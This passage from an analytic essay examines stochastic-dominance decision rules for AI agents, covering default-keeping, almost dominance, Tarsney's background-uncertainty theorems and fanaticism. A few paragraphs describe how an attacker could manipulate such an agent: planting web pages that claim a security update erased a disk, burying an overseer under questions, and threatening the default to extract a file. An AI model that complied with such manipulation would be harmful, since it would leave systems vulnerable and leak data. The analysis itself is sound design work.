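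People seem to behave in a similar way. In *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) found that people stuck disproportionately with the status quo, both in a series of experiments and in faculty members' choices of health and retirement plans. Psychologists often treat this as a bias, but *Choices without preferences* (2025) argues that it can be a rational way to act on incomplete preferences.

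Inertia can be rational, but a particular status quo may still be a poor one to keep. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, point out that a default may reflect what the people who set it knew. If an administration makes the most common pension contribution the default, an employee who knows little about pensions might do well to accept it. They add that such imitation can also lead a whole group to a poor choice. An AI agent's default is much more informative if the designers tested it than if it is just whatever was happening when they switched the agent on.

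A default-keeping agent choosing between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,001 takes whichever option is the default. It keeps the gamble if that is the default, because saving 1,000 people for certain offers no chance of saving 1,001 and so does not dominate the gamble.

A bad default can also make the agent less careful. The rewrite does not dominate leaving the software alone, because it doubles the chance of an outage. But suppose the outdated patch will install itself unless the agent intervenes. This default already has a 20% chance of an outage, so the rewrite dominates it, and the rule now allows the rewrite. Anything that dominates a good default also dominates a worse one, so worsening the default can only add to the risks the agent may take.

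For some systems, doing nothing is the most dangerous option, though designers often think of it as the safe default. An autopilot that stops steering during a landing may crash the plane, so its default would have to be a procedure such as climbing away and circling, which is itself safe only while there is enough fuel. An agent that does nothing while a patient deteriorates or a fire spreads causes harm, even though it never takes a risk that its rule forbids.

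### How often dominance gives an answer

We can estimate how often a default-keeping agent would switch away from the default. Suppose there are n outcomes, ranked from worst to best, and we draw two prospects independently from the same continuous distribution, one as the default and one as a candidate to replace it. Suppose also that relabelling the outcomes would not change the distribution. The candidate then dominates the default with probability 1/n.

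To see why, number the outcomes from 1 (the worst) to n (the best). For each outcome i, let dᵢ be the default's probability of that outcome minus the candidate's. Each prospect's probabilities add up to 1, so the differences add up to 0. The candidate dominates exactly when

d₁ ≥ 0, d₁ + d₂ ≥ 0, d₁ + d₂ + d₃ ≥ 0, and so on,

because each running total measures how much likelier the default is to end at that outcome or a worse one. Exact ties have probability zero and can be ignored.

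The differences can be arranged in a circle. Since the distribution treats all outcomes alike, each of the n places is equally likely to belong to the worst outcome, where the running total starts. The total returns to 0 after one full circuit, and somewhere along the way it reaches its lowest point. If it starts just after that point, it never falls below 0, but if it starts anywhere else, it is below 0 when it reaches that point. Exactly one of the n starting places therefore works, so the probability that the total never falls below 0 is 1/n. For example, if the differences are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3 in circular order, only the start at 0.3 works, with running totals of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.

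Mathematicians call this fact about circles the cycle lemma, and Spitzer (1956), in *A combinatorial lemma and its application to probability theory*, used a lemma of this kind to study sums of random variables. Since either prospect might dominate the other, the chance of any verdict at all is 2/n:

| Ranked outcomes | Chance that the candidate dominates the default | Chance that either dominates the other |
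|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% |

Fried (2019) proved the result in the last column when every mix of probabilities is equally likely, in *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable*. *Relative volume of comparable pairs under semigroup majorization* (Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues, 2024) reached the 1/n figure from quantum physics, where the same ordering describes which states can turn into which others under a restricted set of operations.

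Most candidates that fail to dominate the default fall well short. Any candidate would dominate it if the agent could mix in a large enough chance of the best possible outcome. Cunden and colleagues derive a formula for how large that chance must be when all mixes of outcomes are equally likely. With 100 outcomes, half of all candidates would dominate only if the agent could replace them with the best outcome at least 49% of the time.

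In practice, an agent's plans often share most of their steps with its default, so their probabilities are correlated. Correlation alone does not change the result. If the candidate is the default plus small random changes that treat all outcomes alike, the argument about the circle still works and the chance is still 1/n.

The chance that a candidate dominates the default is higher when it leaves most of the probabilities unchanged. If it changes the probabilities of only three outcomes out of 100, and every assignment of the changes to those three is equally likely, the chance is 1/3. The chance is also higher when the changes tend to move probability from worse outcomes to better ones, as they do when a plan is a better-made version of the default. A competent agent would look for such plans, so 1/n may underestimate the chance for small repairs. For bold plans 1/n is too high, because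 they tend to make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and a plan that adds any probability to the worst outcome never dominates the default.

A longer menu helps a default-keeping agent, which needs only one option that dominates its default. It makes an asking agent ask more often, because one option has to dominate all the others. With three ranked outcomes, independent draws and equally likely mixes, the chances are:

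| Options, including the default | Some option dominates the default | One option dominates all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 64% | 41% |
| 10 | 79% | 28% |

A ranking with only three outcomes is very coarse. With 100 outcomes and nine alternatives to the default, the chance that at least one alternative dominates the default is at most 9%. An agent that asks its overseer whenever no option dominates would have to ask about 98% of its choices with 100 outcomes, even if each choice had only two options. If it made 1,000 choices a day, it would send 980 questions, and the overseer would probably start approving them without reading them.

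### The veto of the worst case

An option dominates the default only if it is at least as likely to reach each level of outcome. The default is certain to do at least as well as its own worst outcome, so a dominating option must be certain to do at least that well too. An option with even a one-in-a-billion chance of doing worse therefore does not dominate, however large its potential benefit.

Suppose an outbreak will kill 1,000 people if the agent keeps to its default. A vaccination programme would save them all, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that 1,001 people die. An agent that keeps to its default whenever no option dominates would let the 1,000 people die. It has too little freedom here, whereas the permissive agent had too much in a case with almost the same numbers.

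Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, compare stocks with bonds. Each year, stocks return 5% with probability 0.1 and 12% with probability 0.9, while bonds return either 7% or 9%. Over 50 years, stocks almost always end up ahead. But they never dominate bonds, because there is a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability that stocks return 5% every year and leave the investor with less than the worst possible run of bonds.

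The safe defaults that make the rule cautious are also the ones the agent will hardly ever leave, because a random candidate is less likely to dominate a safer default. Fried gives a formula for the chance that it does, and every term includes the default's probability of the worst outcome. With three outcomes, the formula is p² + 2pq, where p is the default's probability of the worst outcome and q is its probability of the middle one. If the default gives each outcome a probability of 1/3, a random candidate dominates it 33% of the time. If the default has a 1% chance of the worst outcome and a 50% chance of the middle one, the figure falls to about 1%.

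An agent that never gives any outcome a probability of exactly 0 avoids the absolute veto, because its default then has some chance of leading to every outcome, including the worst. To dominate, the candidate must still be no more likely than the default to produce the worst outcome. The decision to vaccinate could then depend on whether the agent puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion under the programme and two in a billion under the default, or the other way round.

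An attacker can use the veto to keep the agent on its default by persuading it that every alternative carries a slight extra risk of something worse than the default's worst outcome. For example, someone who wants a company to keep running vulnerable software might plant web pages claiming that the security update once erased a disk. If the agent raises its probability of that outcome even slightly, and the default carries no such risk, the update no longer dominates. The story doesn't have to be convincing or the harm terrible, whereas a risk that small would sway an expected value maximiser only if the harm were large enough to make up for its improbability. An agent that asks its overseer whenever no option dominates would send a question about every update, and the attacker might hope that the important ones get lost among them.

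An attacker who can worsen the default can steer the agent. Suppose they threaten to erase the disk unless the agent sends them a file. If sending the file changes nothing else the agent ranks, sending it dominates the default, so the agent complies.

The veto does protect the agent against some swindles. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for money in exchange for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. An expected value maximiser may have to pay if the reward is large enough. A default-keeping agent whose default is to keep the money would refuse, because paying would almost certainly leave it worse off.

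Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, also gives the worst case great weight, but it does not account for how likely that case is. All four options in the server example could end with the server down, so maximin ranks them equally, including the outdated patch. An agent using maximin would also abandon a default with a 99.9% chance of an excellent result for any option with a slightly better worst outcome. A default-keeping agent would switch only if the other option were at least as likely to produce the excellent result.

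### Coarser categories and risk aversion

The simplest way to make one option dominate another more often is to distinguish fewer outcomes. If designers merge 100 outcomes into ten groups of equal size, the chance that a random candidate dominates the default rises from 1% to 10%. The vaccination programme dominates letting the outbreak run if 1,000 and 1,001 deaths fall into the same group.

But the agent then ignores every difference within a category. If the company merged "down" and "slow" into "not fast", the rewrite would dominate all the other options, and the agent would double the risk of an outage without counting this as a drawback. To decide which differences are too small to matter, the designers have to trust their own judgement about magnitudes. The veto also still applies at the edges of categories, for example where one ends at 1,000 deaths and the next begins at 1,001.

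Second-order dominance, which requires agreement only among risk-averse people, adds a different assumption. If F(t) and G(t) are the probabilities that the candidate and the default, respectively, yield t or less, the candidate dominates in this sense when

∫ [G(t) − F(t)] dt ≥ 0, taken up to x, for every level x, with > for at least one.

A candidate can therefore be behind at some levels if it has already gained enough at lower ones. For example, a sure $5 second-order dominates an even gamble between $0 and $10, although first-order dominance doesn't rank the two. The areas in the formula make sense only if outcomes lie on a scale, such as dollars or lives. The designers must trust that scale and be confident that the agent should be risk-averse on it.

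Under this remedy, a candidate still cannot dominate the default if its worst outcome is worse than the default's, because it has no gains lower down to offset the shortfall. Small shortfalls higher up can also block a candidate. Leshno and Levy compare a prospect that pays 9, 15, 30 or 1,000,000, with equal chances, to one that pays 5, 20, 25 or 30. Second-order dominance does not favour the prospect with the million, because someone who had no use for money beyond 20 would prefer the other. If every payment above 20 is counted as 20, the prospect with the million averages 16 and the other averages 16.25.

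### Almost stochastic dominance

Leshno and Levy consider a choice between $1 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. They expect that everyone would take the gamble. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, though, because someone who cared enough about avoiding a zero payoff would choose the $1. Leshno and Levy regard such a person as too unusual to block the comparison.

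Their remedy, almost stochastic dominance, allows small violations. If we plot the two cumulative probabilities as curves, the candidate is behind at some levels and ahead at others. It almost dominates when

area where it is behind ≤ ε × total area between the curves,

where ε is a number between 0 and 0.5 that sets how large a violation the rule will tolerate.

In the million-dollar case, the gamble has a 0.01 chance of paying nothing, so it is behind between $0 and $1 by an area of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Between $1 and $1 million it is ahead by 0.99, an area of about 990,000. The violation is therefore about one part in 100 million, and the gamble almost dominates for any ε larger than that.

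Leshno and Levy prove that one option almost dominates another exactly when it has at least as high an expected utility under every increasing utility function whose steepest slope is at most 1/ε − 1 times its shallowest. The slope at a given amount is the value of a little extra money at that point. In the million-dollar case, someone could prefer the sure dollar only if they valued an extra dollar at least 99 million times more at one point on the scale than at another.

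The choice of ε therefore reflects how much the designers claim to know about magnitudes. With ε at 0.01, slopes may differ by a factor of up to 99, and with ε at 0.1 by a factor of up to 9. Almost dominance becomes ordinary stochastic dominance as ε approaches 0, and expected value maximisation on the given scale as ε approaches 0.5, where all the slopes have to be equal.

With only three outcomes (down, slow and fast), it is easy to work out what the designers need to be sure of. Choosing the rewrite over the small patch lowers the chance of avoiding an outage by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of a fast server by 30. The rewrite is better exactly when moving from "down" to "slow" is worth less than three times as much as moving from "slow" to "fast". Designers who are sure this holds can let the agent rewrite the software without giving it exact scores for the outcomes, and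 those who are sure of the opposite can forbid the rewrite. If they don't know, the agent still can't choose between the two options.

When outcomes are measured in deaths, the vaccination programme almost dominates the default for any ε above about one in a trillion, so the original veto disappears. But the size of the possible harm now matters. Suppose the one-in-a-billion risk is of 8 billion deaths instead of 1,001. The area where the programme is behind is then about 8, and the area where it is ahead is about 1,000. For the verdict to stand, the designers must be sure that no death counts for more than 125 times as much as another. If the possible harm exceeds about a trillion deaths, no ε below 0.5 is enough, and an attacker who can make the agent consider such a harm can freeze it again. Leshno and Levy avoid this by assuming that outcomes lie within a finite range. Designers who rely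 on their rule would have to decide what the worst possible outcome is and keep the agent from considering anything worse.

They would also have to set ε. Leshno and Levy call this a subjective choice and suggest an experiment to inform it. Researchers could offer people a prospect that falls slightly short of dominating another, raise its top prize until 95% of them choose it, and calculate the violation that remains. This would measure how people feel about money, which may be a poor guide to how an agent should weigh outages or deaths. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample to the theorem behind the second-order version of Leshno and Levy's rule and offers a corrected definition.

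These remedies all produce more verdicts by relying on the designers for some information about magnitudes. Tarsney's proposal keeps the strict test and relies on background uncertainty instead.

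## How uncertainty about the rest of the world brings back expected value

Someone choosing a fund for their retirement savings may care only about their total wealth at 65, which is the value of the fund plus the value of their house and other assets. Uncertainty about the house and other assets is background uncertainty. It is the same whichever fund they choose, so it seems irrelevant to the choice.

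*Exceeding Expectations* uses a much larger background, made up of all the value in the world that the agent's choice doesn't affect. Tarsney argues that uncertainty about this background makes the option with the higher expected value dominant in most ordinary choices. If that is right, a dominance rule would lead an agent with this uncertainty to act much like an expected value maximiser.

### Saving two lives or losing one

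Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 lives, but it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because only the gamble could make matters worse. A default-keeping agent whose default is to do nothing would therefore do nothing.

Now suppose the agent ranks outcomes by the total value in the world, measured in lives. The value of everything else is a random quantity that depends neither on the agent's choice nor on how the gamble turns out. For any level x, the gamble affects whether the total reaches x in only two cases. If the background is less than x but by no more than 2, success lifts the total to x or above. If the background is at least x but by less than 1, failure pulls the total below x. The gamble therefore has the better chance of reaching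 x when

0.5 × P > 0.5 × P.

The lower band is twice as wide as the upper one, so the gamble can fall behind at x only if the background's density, its probability per unit of value, is much higher in the upper band. Tarsney gives a simple sufficient condition for dominance. If the density never changes by more than a factor of 2 within a length of 3, the combined width of the bands, the gamble is ahead at every level and so dominates doing nothing.

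Very little uncertainty about the background is enough for the gamble to dominate. If the background follows a Laplace distribution, its density peaks at the centre and is proportional to e^(−|x|/ρ), so it falls by the same proportion with each step outward. A larger ρ makes the curve wider. Over a length of 3, the density changes by at most a factor of e^(3/ρ), which is no more than 2 when ρ is at least 4.33. At ρ = 4.33, the agent is 95% confident that the background lies within about 13 lives of the centre. This condition is stricter than necessary. Solving the inequality exactly shows that the gamble already dominates when the 95% interval is about ±6.2 lives.

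### When the background is uncertain enough

The Upper Bound Theorem in *Exceeding Expectations* extends this condition to other pairs of options. Leave the background out for a moment and plot each option's chance of doing at least as well as each level. One option is ahead at some levels and behind at others. With the background added, it dominates if

area where it is ahead ÷ area where it is behind > the largest factor by which the background density changes within the range of the options' payoffs.

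The gamble's probability of exceeding a given payoff is 0.5 higher than that of doing nothing for payoffs between 0 and 2, an area of 1, and 0.5 lower for payoffs between −1 and 0, an area of 0.5. The ratio of these areas is 2 and the range of payoffs is 3, which gives essentially the earlier condition.

The theorem also settles Jill's choice between drug A, worth a certain 90, and drug B, an even gamble between 100 and −100. Drug A's probability of exceeding a given value is 0.5 higher than drug B's between −100 and 90, an area of 95, and 0.5 lower between 90 and 100, an area of 5, so the ratio of the areas is 19. If the value of everything else has a Laplace distribution with a 95% interval of ±500 on the same scale, its density changes by a factor of at most 3.3 over any range of 200. Because 19 is greater than 3.3, drug A dominates once that value is added, and an agent limited to undominated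 options cannot prescribe drug B.

The same areas appeared in Leshno and Levy's almost stochastic dominance, where designers had to assume that an extra unit of value never matters much more at one point on the scale than at another. Here, background uncertainty replaces that assumption. If someone cares only whether the world's total passes some level, but doesn't know how close the total already is, each extra life they save has roughly the same small chance of carrying it past that level. The same reasoning applies to any other increasing utility function, so each life the agent saves has nearly the same value, however unevenly the function values totals.

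Subtracting the second area from the first gives the difference in expected value, so the ratio is above 1 whenever the first option has the higher expected value. Stretching the background over a wider range brings the factor on the other side down towards 1. With enough stretching, the option with the higher expected value always dominates, provided the background has large tails, meaning that its density in the extremes falls no faster, proportionally, than that of some Laplace distribution.

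A normal distribution doesn't meet this requirement, because its density falls by a larger proportion with each step away from the centre. With a 95% interval of ±500 lives, the decline becomes too steep for the two-lives gamble about 31,000 lives below the centre. The probability that the background is that low is less than one in 10^3,000, but dominance has to hold at every level, so the gamble doesn't dominate doing nothing. The gamble also fails to dominate if the agent is certain that the background can't fall below some minimum, because it could then produce a lower total than doing nothing ever could.

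Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz found the same effect independently, as Tarsney acknowledges. They proved that, for any two gambles with finite expected values, the first has the higher expected value exactly when some independent background risk would make it stochastically dominate the second. If the expected values are equal and the first gamble has the lower variance, some independent background risk gives it second-order dominance over the second. Their theorem shows that a suitable background exists for each pair of gambles, whereas Tarsney's can be used to test a particular background. Adding independent background risk never reverses an existing dominance relation, and it cannot make the option with the lower expected value dominate.

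### Small chances of enormous payoffs

To measure how closely dominance follows expected value, Tarsney uses a Laplace background with a 95% interval of ±500 lives, for which ρ is about 167. An option causes one death with probability 0.5, saves some number of lives with probability p, and otherwise changes nothing. The table gives the value that p must exceed for the option to beat doing nothing. The first two rows are Tarsney's, and the same calculation gives the third:

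| Lives saved on success | For higher expected value | For dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | about 0.25226 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | about 0.0030 |
| 2 million | 0.00000025 | about 0.0030 |

When two lives are at stake, the two standards almost coincide. When 2,000 are at stake, dominance requires a chance of success about 12 times as high as expected value does, and raising the prize further makes almost no difference. If a is the number of lives saved on success, the threshold for dominance is

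0.5 × (e^(1/ρ) − 1) ÷ (1 − e^(−a/ρ)).

As *a* grows, the denominator approaches 1, so the threshold never falls below about 0.0030. Two thousand lives are enough to lift the total past almost any level that the background alone would not have reached, and 2 million lives can do little more.

Heavier tails don't help the long shot. A Cauchy distribution has tails so heavy that its expected value is undefined. With the same 95% interval, it gives thresholds of about 0.25969 for two lives and 0.0095 for 2,000.

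The general result is the Lower Bound Theorem, which gives a necessary condition. One option dominates another only if

its largest lead > the largest value, over all levels x, of ∫ shortfall(x − y) × β(y) dy.

Here β is the background density. The lead is the difference between the two options' chances of reaching a level, without the background, where the option is ahead. The shortfall is the same difference where it is behind. The integral averages the shortfall over the possible backgrounds. For a long shot, the largest lead is typically its probability of success. The background spreads the shortfall out but never removes it, so for any given background some probabilities of success are too small to produce dominance, however large the prize. In the 2,000-life case, the theorem rules out dominance for any p below about 0.0015, half the exact threshold.

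Tarsney applies this to a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a small chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that humanity's future might contain the equivalent of 10^52 lives. The long shot can dominate only if its probability of success is above a threshold, which is roughly 1 divided by the width of the interval that holds the middle 50% of the background distribution. Tarsney considers a width of a billion lives conservative, which puts the threshold at about one in a billion or lower. Replacing 10^52 lives with an infinite payoff would barely change the threshold. If the long shot has a 10^−30 chance of success, its expected value is still 10^22 lives, but the agent may save the one life instead. The threshold rises in proportion to the sure benefit, so against 1,000 lives saved for certain it would be about one in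 a million.

Tarsney has continued to develop the argument. Tarsney's publication list includes an article on the subject, *Expected Value, to a Point*, forthcoming in *Noûs*. The most recent book-length treatment, *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026), argues that in real-world circumstances any view that satisfies a minimal principle of rationality must very often rank options by expected value, though it keeps some freedom in sufficiently extreme cases. This conclusion doesn't depend on the stronger claim that rationality requires only avoiding dominated options. Other arguments for expected value have different starting points, such as the long series of decisions considered in Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*.

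### How uncertain the rest of the world is

*Exceeding Expectations* gives three reasons for thinking that the background has large tails. The first is that thinner tails would require odd confidence. Ignoring some contrived cases, an agent whose background has thin tails must become ever more certain, as the values become more extreme, that one value is likelier than the next. For example, it might have to consider a total of about minus 19 trillion vastly more probable than a total one unit lower, even though no one has evidence that could distinguish the two.

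The second reason is the size of the universe. The number of beings whose welfare matters depends on how many galaxies there are, how many stars each contains, how many populations those stars support, and how large and long-lasting those populations are. The observable universe may contain anywhere from 200 billion to a few trillion galaxies, and cosmologists know of no upper limit on what lies beyond it. Tarsney adopts a prior from cosmology in which, if the universe is finite, the probability density of its volume V is proportional to V^(−5/3). Multiplying a volume by 1,000 then makes the universe only 100 times less likely to exceed it, so the probability declines far more slowly than in a Laplace distribution.

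A vast universe makes the total value of everything else very large, but the two-lives gamble dominates only if the distribution of that total also has a long negative tail. Tarsney gets this tail by giving some probability to average welfare being negative. For an agent certain that life is good on balance, the total would have a minimum of zero, and the gamble would not dominate.

Tarsney's third argument is that uncertainty about which distribution is right is enough to produce large tails. If an agent gives 99% credence to a normal distribution and 1% to one with heavy tails, its overall distribution has heavy tails, because the normal distribution adds almost no probability at the extremes. The agent can avoid them only by giving every heavy-tailed hypothesis a probability of exactly zero. For an ideally rational agent, this is the most persuasive of the three arguments. But an AI system's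 forecasts may not reflect all of that uncertainty, especially if its designers chose a normal distribution for convenience.

### What happens to an agent's caution

If an agent values the total good in the world and has this kind of background uncertainty, the default-keeping rule no longer stops it from gambling with lives. It would accept a 50% chance of killing someone in return for a 50% chance of saving two people, because that gamble dominates doing nothing.

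The uncertainty also makes the agent sensitive again to errors in its values. In the earlier choice between a certain fair outcome worth v and an even gamble between outcomes worth 0 and 10, dominance alone didn't settle the choice for any v. With a Laplace background that has a 95% interval of ±500 on the same scale, the gamble dominates if v is below about 4.93, and the fair outcome dominates if v is above about 5.07. An expected value maximiser switches at 5. If v is really 6 but the agent thinks it is 4, it mistakenly takes the gamble, as an expected value maximiser with the same error would.

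The agent still uses only a ranking, but it now ranks totals, and a ranking of totals contains information about magnitudes. For example, the agent has to decide whether a fair outcome with a background of 3 is better than a good outcome with a background of −1. The first total is v + 3 and the second is 9, so the first is better only if v is above 6. Enough comparisons of this kind determine v. Designers who trust only the order of the three outcomes therefore cannot reliably rank the totals.

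Faulty scores can therefore mislead the agent again. In the first scoring-error example, a safe plan was worth 10 and a bizarre outcome was mistakenly scored at a billion. Suppose an alternative plan has a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome and otherwise achieves nothing. With a Laplace background, the alternative dominates once the background's 95% interval is wider than about ±30 million points, so the agent gives up the safe plan.

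Background uncertainty also makes the agent vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. Suppose the background has a 95% interval of ±3 billion lives, and a stranger promises an astronomical reward that the agent thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being real. Accepting then dominates refusing if the sacrifice is worth less than about 1,000 lives. Even a default-keeping agent would accept if refusing was its default. But unlike an expected value maximiser, the agent cannot be made to give up more just by being promised more, because the amount depends on the probability of the reward and the width of the background.

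Some of these changes are improvements. An agent that may choose any undominated option can no longer choose a 1% chance of saving 1,001 lives over saving 1,000 for certain, because the certain rescue dominates with even a background uncertainty of ±500 lives. The default-keeping agent that let 1,000 people die because a vaccination programme had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 1,001 would now vaccinate them.

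The agent stays more cautious than an expected value maximiser about harms that are large relative to its background uncertainty. If the programme has a one-in-a-billion risk of causing 8 billion deaths, the expected loss is only 8 lives, compared with about 1,000 saved. With a Laplace background, the programme dominates only if the background's 95% interval is wider than about ±3.6 billion lives, so an agent with less uncertainty would keep its default.

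An agent whose values cover only a limited task may also stay cautious. If the server agent cares only whether the server is down, slow or fast tomorrow, events in distant galaxies don't change its ranking, and the risky rewrite still doesn't dominate the small patch. But if designers tell the agent to minimise total downtime over the year, its uncertainty about other outages becomes background uncertainty. The agent may then accept risks that it would have refused when considering only tomorrow. To keep it cautious, the designers would have to define the outcomes so that few outside events add to them.

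Giving such an agent some concern for the wider world could undo this protection. Tarsney's argument applies to any agent for which an option's value depends at least partly on the total good. Suppose the agent treats breaking a rule as equivalent to 1,000 deaths, and its uncertainty about the value of the rest of the world spans a billion lives. That uncertainty is a million times larger than the weight it gives the rule, so for most purposes the agent would weigh the rule against lives much as an expected value maximiser does.

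### Whether distant facts should matter

It seems strange that an agent's uncertainty about distant beings it can never affect should determine whether it must take a risk here. Tarsney tries to make this less strange with the case of Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, who will make only one choice. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years and otherwise none. The risky option has an expected value of 150 years, but his results can't average out over many choices, and Tarsney thinks he may choose either option.

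Suppose Methuselah also has a box that will add a random number of happy or unhappy years to his life after he chooses. The number comes from a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000, so half the time it falls within 10,000 of zero. The certain option, which used to guarantee 100 happy years, now gives him a 50% chance of at least that many, and the risky option gives him about 50.16%. The risky option also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total. He no longer has his original reason for playing safe, and Tarsney concludes that he should take the risk. If an agent cares only about total welfare, it should make no difference whether the extra years come from a box or from strangers in another galaxy.

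The example is convincing for an agent that cares only about the total. It also shows that such an agent gives up the ability to consider the effects of its own action separately. This is a practical drawback for designers, because two agents with the same task and the same evidence about it could act differently if one models the rest of the universe with a normal distribution and the other with a Laplace distribution.

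Some philosophers see this dependence as a reason to accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome can be better than a certain but more modest benefit. Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that people who deny fanatical verdicts must accept that their practical judgements depend on beliefs about far-off events their actions don't affect. A dominance-based agent's judgements do depend on such beliefs, as the Methuselah case shows. But when values are unbounded, accepting stochastic dominance can conflict with ignoring unaffected parts of the world, even for an agent that accepts fanaticism.

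Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, includes this conflict among the arguments against fanaticism: stochastic dominance and separability are jointly inconsistent. Separability is the principle that parts of the world that are the same under both options shouldn't affect the choice. The St. Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, provides an example. Suppose the value on each of two planets depends on such a game. Under one option the planets have separate games, and under the other a single game determines the value on both. The first planet's game is the same either way, and the second planet has the same chances either way, so by separability the options are equally good. But the chances of reaching various totals are:

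| Total value of at least | Separate games | Shared game |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.4375 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two options continue to tie at every power of two, and separate games lead in between, so separate games dominate. Anyone who accepts dominance for such prospects must therefore sometimes take the unaffected planet into account. This weakens the objection that Tarsney's argument depends on irrelevant facts, at least as a reason to prefer a rival theory that also respects dominance.

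### Independence, addition and exact probabilities

The theorems assume that the background is independent of both the agent's choice and the choice's local results. Without independence, even a very uncertain background may not help. Suppose the two-lives gamble succeeds exactly when the rest of the world is better than its median and fails when it is worse. The gamble then always loses a life in the worse worlds, which makes the lowest totals more likely, so it doesn't dominate doing nothing, however wide the background is.

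This kind of dependence is plausible. An agent deciding whether to protect a fish farm may be unsure whether fish can suffer, and the answer would affect both the value of protecting the farm and the value of all the fish elsewhere. To apply the theorems, the agent would have to separate this shared uncertainty from the independent part of the background and show that enough of the independent part remains.

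The theorems also assume that an outcome's value is the sum of a local part and a background part. Tarsney shows that the agent doesn't need to start with numerical values. If its ranking of combinations of local and background parts meets certain conditions, there are values for the parts whose sums match the ranking, and they are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The most important condition is that when two combinations share one part, they rank in the order of their other parts. Total welfare meets this condition, but average welfare doesn't, because adding a moderately happy person raises the average in a miserable world and lowers it in a blissful one.

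Finally, the agent needs precise probabilities. The two-lives gamble leads by at most about 0.15 percentage points with a background of ±500 lives, and by at most about one in four billion with a background of ±3 billion. An error or hidden dependence of that size could remove the lead at some level, and the gamble would then no longer dominate. The agent's decision about a nearby emergency could therefore depend on tiny differences in the probabilities it assigns to the value of the universe.

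Designers could use this fragility to preserve caution by following Bewley and requiring dominance under every distribution in a set. The agent would then turn down the two-lives gamble if the set contained even one normal background independent of the local results. Under this requirement, the distribution with the thinnest tails can block the gamble, whereas averaging the distributions, as in Tarsney's third argument, would give the agent the heaviest tails in the set. However, the requirement also brings back the worst-case veto, so the agent would again refuse to vaccinate.

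### Infinite and unbounded value

Heavy tails can also undermine expected value. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence plausibly supports a distribution over the value of humanity's future for which the expected total is undefined, as with the Cauchy distribution. Expected value theory alone then cannot rank any real-world option above any other. Dominance can still rank some of them. In Methuselah's case, the Cauchy background makes the expected total undefined for both options, but one still dominates the other.

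Tarsney finds a similar advantage when payoffs can be infinite. If one option has a 1% chance of an infinitely good outcome, a second has a 10% chance, and both give 10 otherwise, then both have infinite expected value. An expected value maximiser may choose either, but the second dominates the first. If there is also some chance of an infinitely bad outcome, the expected values are undefined, but dominance can still favour the option that makes the good outcome likelier and the bad one less likely. Dominance allows either choice between a certain 10 and a gamble with a 99% chance of 9 and a 1% chance of an infinite payoff, while expected value requires the gamble.

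Background uncertainty also limits this freedom. With a Laplace background and ρ = 1,000, a 1% chance of an infinite payoff stochastically dominates any certain payoff up to slightly more than 10. An agent that follows stochastic dominance must choose the gamble over those payoffs, but it may choose a larger certain payoff over the gamble.

An infinite world is harder to handle than an infinite payoff. If the universe already contains infinitely many beings, the total may be infinite whatever the agent does, or may have no definite value. Saving two lives then doesn't add to a finite total, so the theorems don't apply as they stand. Tarsney leaves the problem largely open because philosophers disagree about how to compare infinite worlds, and adds that it is at least as serious for expected value as for stochastic dominance.

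Russell shows that the outcome-by-outcome test that went wrong for Inga's cafés can also fail when values are infinite. Sepehr is deciding whether to eat a forbidden fruit. He will go to Hell if he eats it and to Heaven if he refrains. Hell has an uncountable sequence of circles, each better than those before it, and he would be certain to land above any particular one. Heaven's circles start with the best and get worse, and he would be certain to land below any particular one. Both choices are therefore certain to turn out at least as well as any given circle of Hell, and neither has any chance of turning out as well as any given circle of Heaven. Compared outcome by outcome, eating the fruit seems as good as refraining.

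Russell's repaired definition avoids the mistake here too, because Sepehr is certain to end up somewhere in Heaven only if he refrains. The example is artificial, but some plausible rankings of worlds with infinitely many future generations also cannot be represented by real numbers. The repaired definition can still compare prospects under those rankings, but Tarsney's theorems don't apply to them, because the theorems require adding payoffs and measuring the distances between them.

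## Using stochastic dominance under moral uncertainty

In the cases so far, the agent had a single ranking of outcomes and was unsure only which outcome its choice would bring. An agent can also be unsure how to rank outcomes because it doesn't know which moral principles are correct. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. For example, someone may know exactly what a lie will lead to and still not know whether telling it would be wrong.

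In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) gives several reasons to expect a lot of moral uncertainty. Thoughtful people still disagree about basic moral questions after centuries of argument. Most people now condemn practices that earlier societies accepted, such as slavery, and our descendants will probably condemn some of ours. People also tend to be overconfident wherever researchers can check their judgement, so they are probably overconfident about morality too. The designers of an AI agent have the same reasons to doubt the principles they give it.

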